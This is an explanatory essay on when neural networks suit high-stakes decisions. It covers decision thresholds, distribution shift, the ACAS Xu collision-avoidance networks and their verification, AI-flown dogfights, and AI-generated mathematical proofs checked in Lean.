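# Which high-stakes decisions suit neural networks, beyond recognising patterns in images and sound

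## What separates a decision from a recognition task

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. Its rules are not written by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the weights on examples until the program's answers are mostly right. Neural networks first succeeded at recognition tasks, which consist of naming or locating what is present in an image, a sound or a sensor signal. In a decision task, the program chooses or recommends an action, and how good that action was depends on what happens next. Examples include turning an aircraft away from another one and giving a feverish patient antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive. Engineers, doctors, forecasters and military staffs have tried neural networks on such decisions, with very uneven results. Much of the unevenness comes from how networks learn.

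### How a network learns, and why perception suited it

Training uses pairs of an input, x, and its correct answer, y, called the label. For a program that tells cats from dogs, x is the grid of pixel values in a photograph and y is the word "cat" or "dog". The network computes an answer from x, and a formula called the loss function measures how far that answer is from the label, giving a larger number for a worse answer. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that number. It repeats this many times with successive small batches of pairs.

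The *Dive into Deep Learning* textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* distinguishes the average loss on the training pairs, which can be calculated, from the average loss over the whole population of cases, which usually cannot. Training lowers the first average in the hope of lowering the second, which is what the user cares about. This is reasonable as long as the training pairs resemble the cases that come later.

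Photographs and speech meet that condition unusually well. They exist in enormous numbers. People mostly agree about what a picture shows, so the ground truth (the independently established right answer used to score an output) is easy to collect. The things pictured also change little from year to year. When a network mistakes a cat for a dog, anyone who looks at the picture can see the error at once, without waiting for an outcome. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) reports that deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use as a test, from 26% to under 3%.

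Perception errors can be deadly. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The perception software had switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. The right label was clear afterwards, but for many decisions people have to argue about what the right answer was, sometimes for years.

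### The parts of a decision

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data are what one knows about the situation. Prediction means using that information to fill in what is missing, which includes both forecasting tomorrow's rain and naming the animal in a photograph. Judgement means determining what is wanted and how bad each kind of error would be, and action means carrying out the choice. A recognition task is nearly all prediction, the part that neural networks have made easier.

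*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) gives an example of a decision that prediction alone cannot settle. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet compared with carrying it.

A little algebra makes the division exact. Suppose there are two options, to act or to wait, and some harmful event either comes or does not. Acting when nothing comes is a false alarm, with cost C_FA. Waiting when the event does come is a miss, with cost C_M. (Both costs are measured against having chosen rightly, so a right choice costs nothing.) If the event has probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average and waiting costs p × C_M. Acting is the cheaper option when p × C_M is larger than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

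act if p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. In 1,000 cases that each have a 1% chance of the event, acting every time produces about 990 false alarms, while waiting every time produces about ten misses. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 99, each policy does about 990 units of harm, and acting does less harm than waiting once the chance rises above 1%.

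The network can supply p, but not how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, because the pairs it learned from record what happened and not how much anybody minded. Suppose two hospitals run the same network on the same patient and both get 3%. If one judges a miss to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold is 1% and it should treat. If the other judges a miss to be nine times as bad, its threshold is 10% and it should wait. More training would not settle which hospital is right. A developer can build a ratio into the loss function by penalising misses more heavily, but then the developer has made the judgement, possibly without the doctors knowing. Training on past decisions doesn't solve the problem either, since the network copies whatever ratio earlier doctors acted on.

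The rule also depends on two other conditions. The first is that the predictions are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. If a network predicts 0.5% where the true frequency is 2%, a hospital with a 1% threshold will wait in cases where the expected harm from waiting is about twice that from acting. Checking calibration at low probabilities takes a lot of data, because 1,000 cases at 1% contain only about ten events. The second condition is that acting averts the harm. Nobody can observe whether a drug would have saved a patient who did not receive it, because that is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened had someone taken a different action.

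### When the world moves away from the examples

All of this supposes that p still holds on the day of use. Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use, can spoil it in two ways. Write P(x,y) for the probability of meeting input x together with answer y. Then

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x)

where P(x) says how often each kind of input turns up, and P(y|x) says how likely each answer is once the input is known, or loosely, what the input means. Either factor can change while the other stays put.

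A change in P(x) alone is called covariate shift. In the textbook's example, a program learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but there were none among the training photographs. A change in P(y|x) is called concept shift. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of food stamps, the American food aid for poorer households. Each state has its own eligibility rules, so households with the same income and family size can receive food stamps in one state but not in another.

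The two call for different repairs. For a change in the inputs, Dive into Deep Learning describes giving more weight to those training examples that resemble the new cases, which requires no new labels. It does require that every kind of new case had some chance of appearing in training. A change in meaning is worse, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, calls it perhaps the hardest to adapt to, because P(y|x) is exactly what the program tries to learn. It can also be invisible. If people swapped the words "cat" and "dog" overnight, the photographs coming in would look the same as before, and only fresh labels would reveal that every answer was now wrong. (The line between the two shifts is less clean than the formula suggests. Where new inputs do not overlap with the old ones at all, the usual measure of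 a change in P(y|x) is ill-defined, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows.)

Perception also had the advantage of consistent labels. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* that people label pictures the same way wherever the pictures come from, so in computer vision it is mostly the inputs that change. In tables of records, such as incomes or insurance status, the relationship between a record and the outcome tends to change, because the table leaves out variables that matter. Decisions about people usually rest on records like these. Zeng, Liu and colleagues add that gradient-boosted trees, which are not neural networks, were still the best methods for such tables.

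Missing variables can reverse the relationship a model learns, as well as make its predictions less accurate. Reddy and colleagues showed this in a small artificial example that used linear regression rather than a neural network. Within every group of data, y rose with x, but a hidden variable differed between the groups, and a model given only x learned that y falls as x rises.

A few labelled examples from a new setting can improve a network's performance there. Zeng's team trained networks on records from one US state, tested them on another, and then trained them further on just 32 labelled records from the new state. For predicting public health insurance, this raised performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points over the worst 500 pairs. Thirty-two labels are easy to find for insurance, but they may never exist for decisions about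 war.

Decision tasks suffer from both shifts too. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a network that sets traffic lights from the number of cars in each lane. Traffic may grow heavier than it was in training, which changes the inputs, or the same queue may develop differently over the next few minutes, which changes what the inputs mean. Even small changes can sharply reduce performance. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second but lost easily to human champions after a slight change to the track.

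A decision can also shift the data a model relies on, whereas classifying a photograph of a cat does not change the photograph. Suppose a bank's model finds that people in Oxford shoes repay their loans and people in trainers do not. If the bank starts lending by footwear, applicants will soon wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. These applicants mean the bank no harm, but spammers deliberately try to defeat a spam filter by rewriting their messages until it no longer catches them.

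### Cheap prediction and what it makes dearer

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that good data and clear judgement are complements of prediction, as butter is of bread. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, and as machine learning makes prediction cheaper, data and judgement become more valuable. For example, a hospital that can compute a risk score for every patient every hour needs judgement to decide which scores should bring a nurse, a question it didn't face when it had no scores.

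Sometimes people can answer such a question once, in advance, and a machine can then apply the answer to every case. Some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment. Others, such as diabetes or depression, leave a choice that depends on the patient, so whoever is handling the case must make a new judgement for each prediction. The feasibility of automation therefore depends on the supply of data and the difficulty of the judgement. The four combinations below come from a 2020 paper, the forerunner of the article.

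| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Machines can take over the task. Example: logistics and administration | Automation is risky. Example: a weapon that fires on the wrong target |
| Difficult judgement | People decide with a machine's help, and must guide and audit it. Example: intelligence and planning | People keep the task. Example: strategy and command |

Rio Tinto's self-driving mining trucks belong in the top left box. Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, reports that the company has abundant data on predictable routes and that people rarely need to step in unless something blocks the road. The top right box, where the order is clear but the data are sparse, is more worrying, because a clear order makes a task look ready for automation and the machine will carry it out even if its data are poor. Few people would think of automating a task that combines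 sparse data with difficult judgement.

The framework is an argument from economics with illustrations, and it gives no measure of when data is plentiful or a judgement difficult. Lindsay's 2023 claim that judgement remains a wholly human task is also dated, because a large language model (a neural network trained on text that answers, writes and reasons in words) can now produce a figure for C_M on request, with supporting arguments. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes military AI as already drawing elements of judgement into the system. I think the economic point still holds, because somebody must decide whether to adopt any such figure and answer for the result.

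### Five questions for every case

The table leaves out how long it takes to learn whether an output was right, and what happens if it was wrong. Lindsay cites a longer list of conditions that favour machine learning, by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. It includes well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, and clear feedback on clearly definable goals. It also includes no need for long chains of reasoning, a condition that progress in machine reasoning has since made outdated. Five questions cover these considerations, the threshold rule and the two kinds of shift.

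1. Is the goal stated? Someone has to have said what counts as success and how much worse one error is than the other, before the network's probability can lead to an action.

2. Are there enough relevant examples? Relevance matters as much as number. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines* warns against supposing that records of people driving Teslas would serve for soldiers driving tanks on a battlefield.

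3. Can the output be checked, and how soon? A forecast of tomorrow's rain meets its ground truth tomorrow. A recommendation that someone followed may never meet it, because the alternative never happened.

4. Does the world, or an opponent, change? If an AI becomes good at solving a given problem, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to change the problem.

5. Can an error be undone? A warehouse can send back a wrong delivery, and the mistake becomes one more training example. Nobody can call back a missile that has hit the wrong building.

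## Avoiding collisions between aircraft

A collision avoidance system is the last protection against two aircraft colliding in mid-air, after flight planning, air traffic control and the pilots' visual lookout. It acts mainly in the last minute before a possible collision, when it advises the crew or the autopilot which way to go. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate for jet transport at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970.

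Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which runs on hand-written if-then rules. It projects both aircraft's flight paths in straight lines and advises the pilot to climb or descend if the paths come too close. The rules are hard to improve because engineers struggle to predict how a small edit might change the collision risk and the number of alarms. The successor to TCAS, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a calculation. Its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, has become one of the most closely studied cases of using neural networks for a safety-critical decision.

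### From a model of the encounter to a table of scores

The designers of ACAS Xu treat an encounter as a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical model made up of states (the possible situations), actions, costs, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the aircraft got there. Seven variables describe a state:

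- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed
- v_int, the intruder's speed
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- a_prev, the previous advisory

The system can issue five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees a second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees a second). The model takes the previous advisory as an input because it has no other memory, and the system should not switch between left and right every second.

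Each advisory a in each state s gets a score, which is the cost to expect from giving that advisory now and the best ones afterwards:

Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) × min Q(s′,a′)

Here c(s,a) is the immediate cost, the sum runs over every possible next state s′, and the minimum is the lowest score of any advisory a′ in that state. Dynamic programming solves the equation by working backwards from states whose outcome is known, such as a collision. The system then gives the advisory with the lowest score. The designers set the costs once, before any flight, by judging how much worse a near-collision is than a needless alert.

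The full table of scores takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a version 180 times smaller, which leaves out states where the scores change smoothly. That version still holds 120 million states with five scores each and needs over 2 GB. The paper estimates that older certified flight computers could handle about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

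### Forty-five small networks

Julian and his co-authors trained a neural network to compute the five scores from the seven variables. Few training tasks have such complete ground truth, because the table gives the correct scores for every state on its grid.

The best and second-best advisories often have nearly the same score, so a small numerical error can swap them and turn the aircraft the wrong way. With an ordinary loss function, the network matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. The team then penalised errors more heavily when they narrowed the gap between the best advisory's score and the others, which raised agreement to 90–94%.

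The single network was also about 50 times slower than looking up the table. The team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ, so only one has to run at a time. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers, with 45 units per layer in the 2018 paper and 50 in the version that other researchers later analysed. Together, the networks need about 2.4 MB of storage, a thousandth of what the table needs.

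In 10 million simulated encounters, the table had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.472 per 10,000. The first set of small networks did worse, at 1.846, and the final set did slightly better, at 1.451. If every encounter counted equally, the table had 1,472 near mid-air collisions and the final networks had 1,451, a difference small enough to be chance. The final networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table.

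Averages like these can hide where the errors fall. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the certified tables that ACAS Xu uses in operation. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where the tables advised a turn, which is where a wrong answer does most harm. Some of this gap may come from a mismatch of versions, because the networks learned from an earlier table of 120 million states, while the operational tables have about 450 million.

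The same team also compressed the tables without a neural network. They used binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the state, with branches merged where they lead to the same answers. The diagrams reproduced every advisory exactly, cut each of the five tables from 944 MB to under 3 MB, and on average ran faster than the networks on every computer tested. However, they store only the advisories, not the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when several intruders approach at once. A memory shortage first justified the networks, but for a single intruder it no longer requires an approximation.

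### Proving a property of a network

Simulation covers only the encounters that somebody thought to simulate. Formal verification is meant to cover the others by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for the ACAS Xu networks in *Reluplex*.

Each of a network's 300 hidden units adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

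ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on unchanged and is called active, and if the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero and is called inactive. Each case is a simple linear equation. If someone knew which case applied to every unit, the whole network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which a standard method called simplex solves quickly. But nobody knows the cases in advance, and they can differ from one input to the next. Each unit doubles the number of combinations to check, so the network's 300 units give 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

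Reluplex avoids most of these cases. It searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the desired property. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairs them one by one, splitting a unit into its two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. For example, if a unit computes 2u − v + 1, where u lies between 1 and 2 and v between 0 and 1, the sum is at least 2, so the unit is always active and needs no split. In practice, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, so the property holds.

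One property that the team proved is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network will not advise clear of conflict. In feet, radians and feet per second, the condition is:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
ψ ≥ 3.10
v_own ≥ 980
v_int ≥ 960

For every input that meets the conditions in all five lines, "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest of the five scores. The angles place the intruder within about 3.5 degrees of straight ahead, flying in nearly the opposite direction. The proof covered 42 networks and took just under eight hours.

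Among the other nine properties, one check ran out of time and another found an input on which a network disagreed with the table. The team planned to retrain that network. Verification tools have since become much faster. The original checks took from seconds to days, while *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) set 186 checks on the same networks with a limit of 116 seconds each.

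### What the proof leaves out

The inequalities show that a network can satisfy a single property without preventing a collision. Two aircraft approaching each other at 980 and 960 feet per second close the gap at 1,940 feet per second, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. If they are at the same height, a turn of 3 degrees a second is then far too late to prevent a collision, even though the network's answer is sensible. Safety depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to each.

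Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested that whole loop. They made assumptions that favoured the networks, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to make the number of cases finite. They then worked backwards from every possible near-collision, one second at a time, running the networks to see which earlier states could have led there. If a chain reached back to a point where the intruder was still out of range, the networks had steered the aircraft from a safe start into a near-collision.

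The search usually found such a chain in under a minute. The near-collisions still happened when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. A system can therefore cause some collisions even if it reduces them on average.

They could prove safety only for the rounded version of the system, and only when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second they found another near-collision. Random simulation would probably have missed it, because in 150 million simulated encounters of the same kind, in which the two aircraft started at different heights, no near-collision occurred when the aircraft's own speed was above 343 feet per second.

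Another weak point is that verifiers usually treat numbers as exact, while flight computers round them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which equals 1. A common number format cannot store the last digit of 2^53 + 1, so a computer that rounds down and works from left to right gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A verifier and a flight computer that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results, which could change the advisory when two have nearly equal scores.

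Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee a correct proof. Some newer verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tested ways of shortening these proofs on the ACAS Xu networks. Checking the proofs guards against mistakes in the verifier, but not against errors caused by a flight computer that rounds numbers differently from the verifier.

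The property can also be the wrong one. When Boniol's team checked the ten properties against the operational tables, several that Reluplex had proved for networks were false for the tables, though the head-on property above held for all five. Either the tables give bad advice in those states or the engineers specified the wrong properties, and verification can't determine which.

The tables are computed from a model of the encounter whose probabilities describe how intruders usually fly, so they are optimal only if intruders keep flying that way. A network that copied the tables perfectly would have the same limitation. TCAS has already been affected by this kind of distribution shift. Its rules assumed the traffic densities and aircraft performance of the 1990s, and it began to give many needless alarms as traffic increased. Drones and electric air taxis that can hover or brake in mid-air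 may make the assumptions behind ACAS X outdated too.

### What regulators accept

ACAS X is an international standard, but the certified version of ACAS Xu gets its advisories from tables rather than neural networks. Aviation authorities are still working out what evidence they would want before allowing a learned component to do such a job.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) summarises what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects. An applicant must quantify how far the network's performance could drop on new inputs, verify the network against written requirements, and show that it stays stable in all the conditions it is meant for, including rare ones. Testing alone cannot do this, since no finite set of tests covers every input. Developers have fitted learned components into the existing process for less critical functions,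 such as the perception task of recognising runway signs, but the existing methods are not enough for the most critical functions.

Christensen and his co-authors propose a way to correct a network's errors in collision avoidance. They train a network, run it on every state in the original table, and record each state it gets wrong, with the right answer, in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the computer looks in the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combination is correct at every point on the grid, and a worse network only makes the second table longer. On a simplified, open-source version of the horizontal system, the networks got at least 97% of states right, and the whole package was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table. The guarantee covers only points on the grid, so the system would have to round each reading to the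 nearest one. The method also depends on having a complete table of right answers, which hardly any other decision has.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 it also extended its concept paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of binding rules, to more advanced automation (Level 3) and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. These rules matter more than the European Union's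 general AI law because that law leaves civil aviation mainly to its own regulations, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains.

### Air combat, where the other pilot adapts

The US military has flown neural networks in a real fighter aircraft, in a task that resembles collision avoidance in geometry and speed. In the 2020 AlphaDogfight trials, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, programs flew simulated F-16s in dogfights (close combat). They went undefeated against a military pilot who also flew in the simulator, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

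Nobody has a table of right answers for a dogfight, or millions of recorded fights to learn from, so the simulator supplied the training data. In reinforcement learning, the program tries a manoeuvre, the simulator calculates what happens next, and a reward for good results adjusts the network's weights to make the choices that led to them more likely. A computer can run far more fights than any air force could fly. However, the network learns to fight under the simulator's physics and against the simulator's opponents, rather than real ones.

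In December 2022 developers loaded their software onto the X-62A, an F-16 modified for flight tests. It made 12 flights that month, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. The first opponents were simulated, as were the weapons. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", in a statement carried by the defence magazine ADBR. Such differences are a form of concept shift, because the same control input in the same situation no longer has quite the same result. Breaking Defense reported that the teams responded by changing the software between flights, sometimes within a day.

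The X-62A then flew against an F-16 with a human pilot in 2023, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to nose-to-nose passes. In these passes the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reported that safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout the 21 test flights and never had to take over. That is an impressive start, but 21 flights are far too few to establish a low failure rate.

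A dogfight is a different kind of problem from collision avoidance because the opponent adapts. The model behind ACAS Xu uses a fixed probability, P(s′|s,a), that the current state s and advisory a will lead to the next state s′. The probability can be fixed because an ordinary intruder isn't studying the system in order to hit it. In a dogfight, the next state also depends on the opponent's move, b, so the probability becomes P(s′|s,a,b), and the opponent can choose b based on what the network did last time. If a pilot finds that the network always turns sharply left when attacked from a certain angle, the pilot can attack from that angle every time. The network's record against earlier opponents is then weak evidence of how it will do in the next fight.

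A proof that covered every possible behaviour of the intruder would remove that worry, but it would be far harder to obtain than the one Bak and Tran attempted. The networks they tested failed even against an intruder that only flew straight. Bak and Tran also point out that a faster intruder that manoeuvres to hit the aircraft can defeat any avoidance system.

Dogfighting shares some of the features that made ACAS Xu a good candidate for a neural network. The goal is clear, and each fight produces a result within minutes. But the US Air Force has not disclosed who won the fights between the X-62A and the F-16. The published results show that the software could fly safely close to another aircraft, which is evidence of its ability to avoid collisions more than its ability to fight.

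## Mathematical proof and the limits of machine reasoning

Mathematics is a good test of whether neural networks can reason, meaning reach a conclusion through many steps that each follow from earlier ones. It has no opponent who adapts, and a correct proof stays correct. Planning an operation or choosing a treatment also takes reasoning, and for years many researchers doubted that networks could do it.

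### The dispute over reasoning

In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus made the best-known case for doubting that neural networks can reason. He argued that deep learning (training networks with many layers) needs far more examples than people do, transfers poorly to new situations and struggles with open-ended inference. On this view, a network that seems to reason is matching patterns from its training data.

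In 2024 a team at Apple tested large language models on school arithmetic, using a set of problems named GSM-Symbolic. The models' scores fell when the team changed the names and numbers in familiar problems, even though the reasoning stayed the same. Scores fell much further when the team added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

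Shojaee and colleagues, another team at Apple, compared reasoning models with standard models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. The team tested both kinds on puzzles that it could make steadily larger. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, with less text, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds scored zero on large puzzles, which the team interpreted as a fundamental limit that long working only postpones.

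A reply soon followed, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. It objected that the models had run into limits on how much text they could produce, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. It also objected to using the number of moves as a measure of difficulty.

The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the last objection. In this puzzle, a stack of disks must be moved between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks it takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, and the same simple method works for any N. Suppose a solver knows the method perfectly but gets one move in a thousand wrong. It completes the 127 moves for seven disks about 88% of the time, the 1,023 moves for ten disks about 36% of the time, and the 32,767 moves for 15 disks practically never. Its score collapses to zero even though its accuracy on each move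 stays the same. A collapse therefore can't show that a model does not reason, but anyone who needed the 15-disk answer would still have a wrong one.

People also fail at simple reasoning, and not only through carelessness. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares everyday reasoning in people and language models, using questions such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if Ali faces the city and then turns right (it is on Ali's left). The researchers gave 70 people the questions they had got wrong again, and found their answers moderately consistent. If people reason partly by matching patterns, finding that a network does so doesn't settle whether it reasons.

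### What networks have proved since

The dispute changed once networks began to settle open problems, though the first big announcement was false. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published answers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

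Real solutions came within months. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that Erdős had posed in 1946. In September OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On October 6 it released 722 manuscripts that settled 372 problems or groups of problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude.

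The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It concerns systems of equations of the form

x_i − x_j = b_ij (mod p)

where "mod p" means counting round a clock with p hours. With p = 7, the equation x_1 − x_2 = 3 and the value x_2 = 5 give x_1 = 8, which is 1 on a seven-hour clock. Each equation allows exactly one value for one variable once the other is known, hence "unique". If all the equations can hold together, a solution is easy to find, by guessing one value and following the equations from variable to variable. The conjecture is that when only 99% of them can hold together, finding values that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems that researchers believe no efficient method can solve.

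*New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes a result that limits how close any efficient program can come to satisfying as many of a set of demands as possible. It compares the demands to wedding guests' seating requests. At that time mathematicians were about halfway to proving the conjecture, which some had expected to be false.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In *Podcast about the Topic*, her husband Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes her first reaction to the proof, which was that the paper was too badly written to read without AI help. After studying it for several weeks with Khot and others, she could lecture on it, and she concluded that the new idea lay in a code (a way of representing information with redundancy) that nobody had used before.

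Not every result is so original. Scientific American reported that the key step in one OpenAI result combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, and credited the model with superhuman patience more than with any profound leap. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the step "creative and at the same time elementary". But human mathematicians also combine known ideas, and the new code in the Unique Games proof is hard to describe as matching an old pattern. The view that networks cannot reason at all is no longer tenable, but for high-stakes use it matters more how often their reasoning goes wrong and who notices the errors.

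### How a checker changes the odds

The Unique Games proof came with a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. The author states the theorem exactly and then gives a proof. A proof on paper skips steps that its readers can fill in, but in Lean every step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and accepts or rejects the proof.

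Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving computer code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Translating a serious proof into Lean used to take a team of volunteers. Now AI writes the Lean code as well, and Anthropic finished a translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem around the start of September 2026.

A checker makes an unreliable network useful. If each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

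1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at a proof independently has a 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts is right is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. On average, four of the 200 are right, and a proof checker can reject the others with little computation. Without the checker, someone would have to read all 200 to find the four, and an attempt picked at random would be right 2% of the time.

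The sum assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same 2% chance, but a success rate averaged over many problems doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems for its October release and solved roughly 9% of them, using an average of about three hours' computing for each solution. If the model would solve those 9% every time and the others never, repeating the attempts would solve no more problems. The sum therefore needs the success rate on the particular problem. OpenAI measured that rate for the geometry problem from May by running its models on it repeatedly with different amounts of computing. It has not released data on which of the 4,000 problems the model failed to solve.

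The calculation also assumes that the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong proof. If it accepted 1% of the 196 wrong attempts, about two would pass along with the four correct ones, so about a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. That share would be higher if correct attempts were rarer.

A long argument without a checker can be unreliable even when each step is very likely to be right. If an argument needs 100 steps, each right with probability 99%, and the errors are independent and go uncorrected, the whole argument is right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If a checker catches each wrong step and the network gets a second try, each step succeeds 99.99% of the time and the whole argument about 99% of the time.

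Only 127 of the problems solved in the October release came with formal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Within days, three of the 722 manuscripts had been removed, all from the group without Lean proofs, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI*, and a sign error invalidated a partial result on the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. Three is a small number, especially since, as Mowshowitz points out, many mathematicians would love to find a mistake. But many of the papers run to over 100 pages, and few people have read them closely.

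Checking by machine can also be much faster than checking by hand. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a sloppy, joking note and called his own Lean code "full of garbage". Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* relates that other people still confirmed the proof quickly by running the code, then cut it to 300,000 lines and later to 76,000. They did not need to trust Alpöge or Claude, because Lean checks the finished proof and not the program that wrote it. For the same reason, nobody had to prove a property of the network itself, as the researchers on collision avoidance had to.

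### Someone must still read the statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Lean removes the need to trust the model behind ten results that OpenAI released in August, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem.

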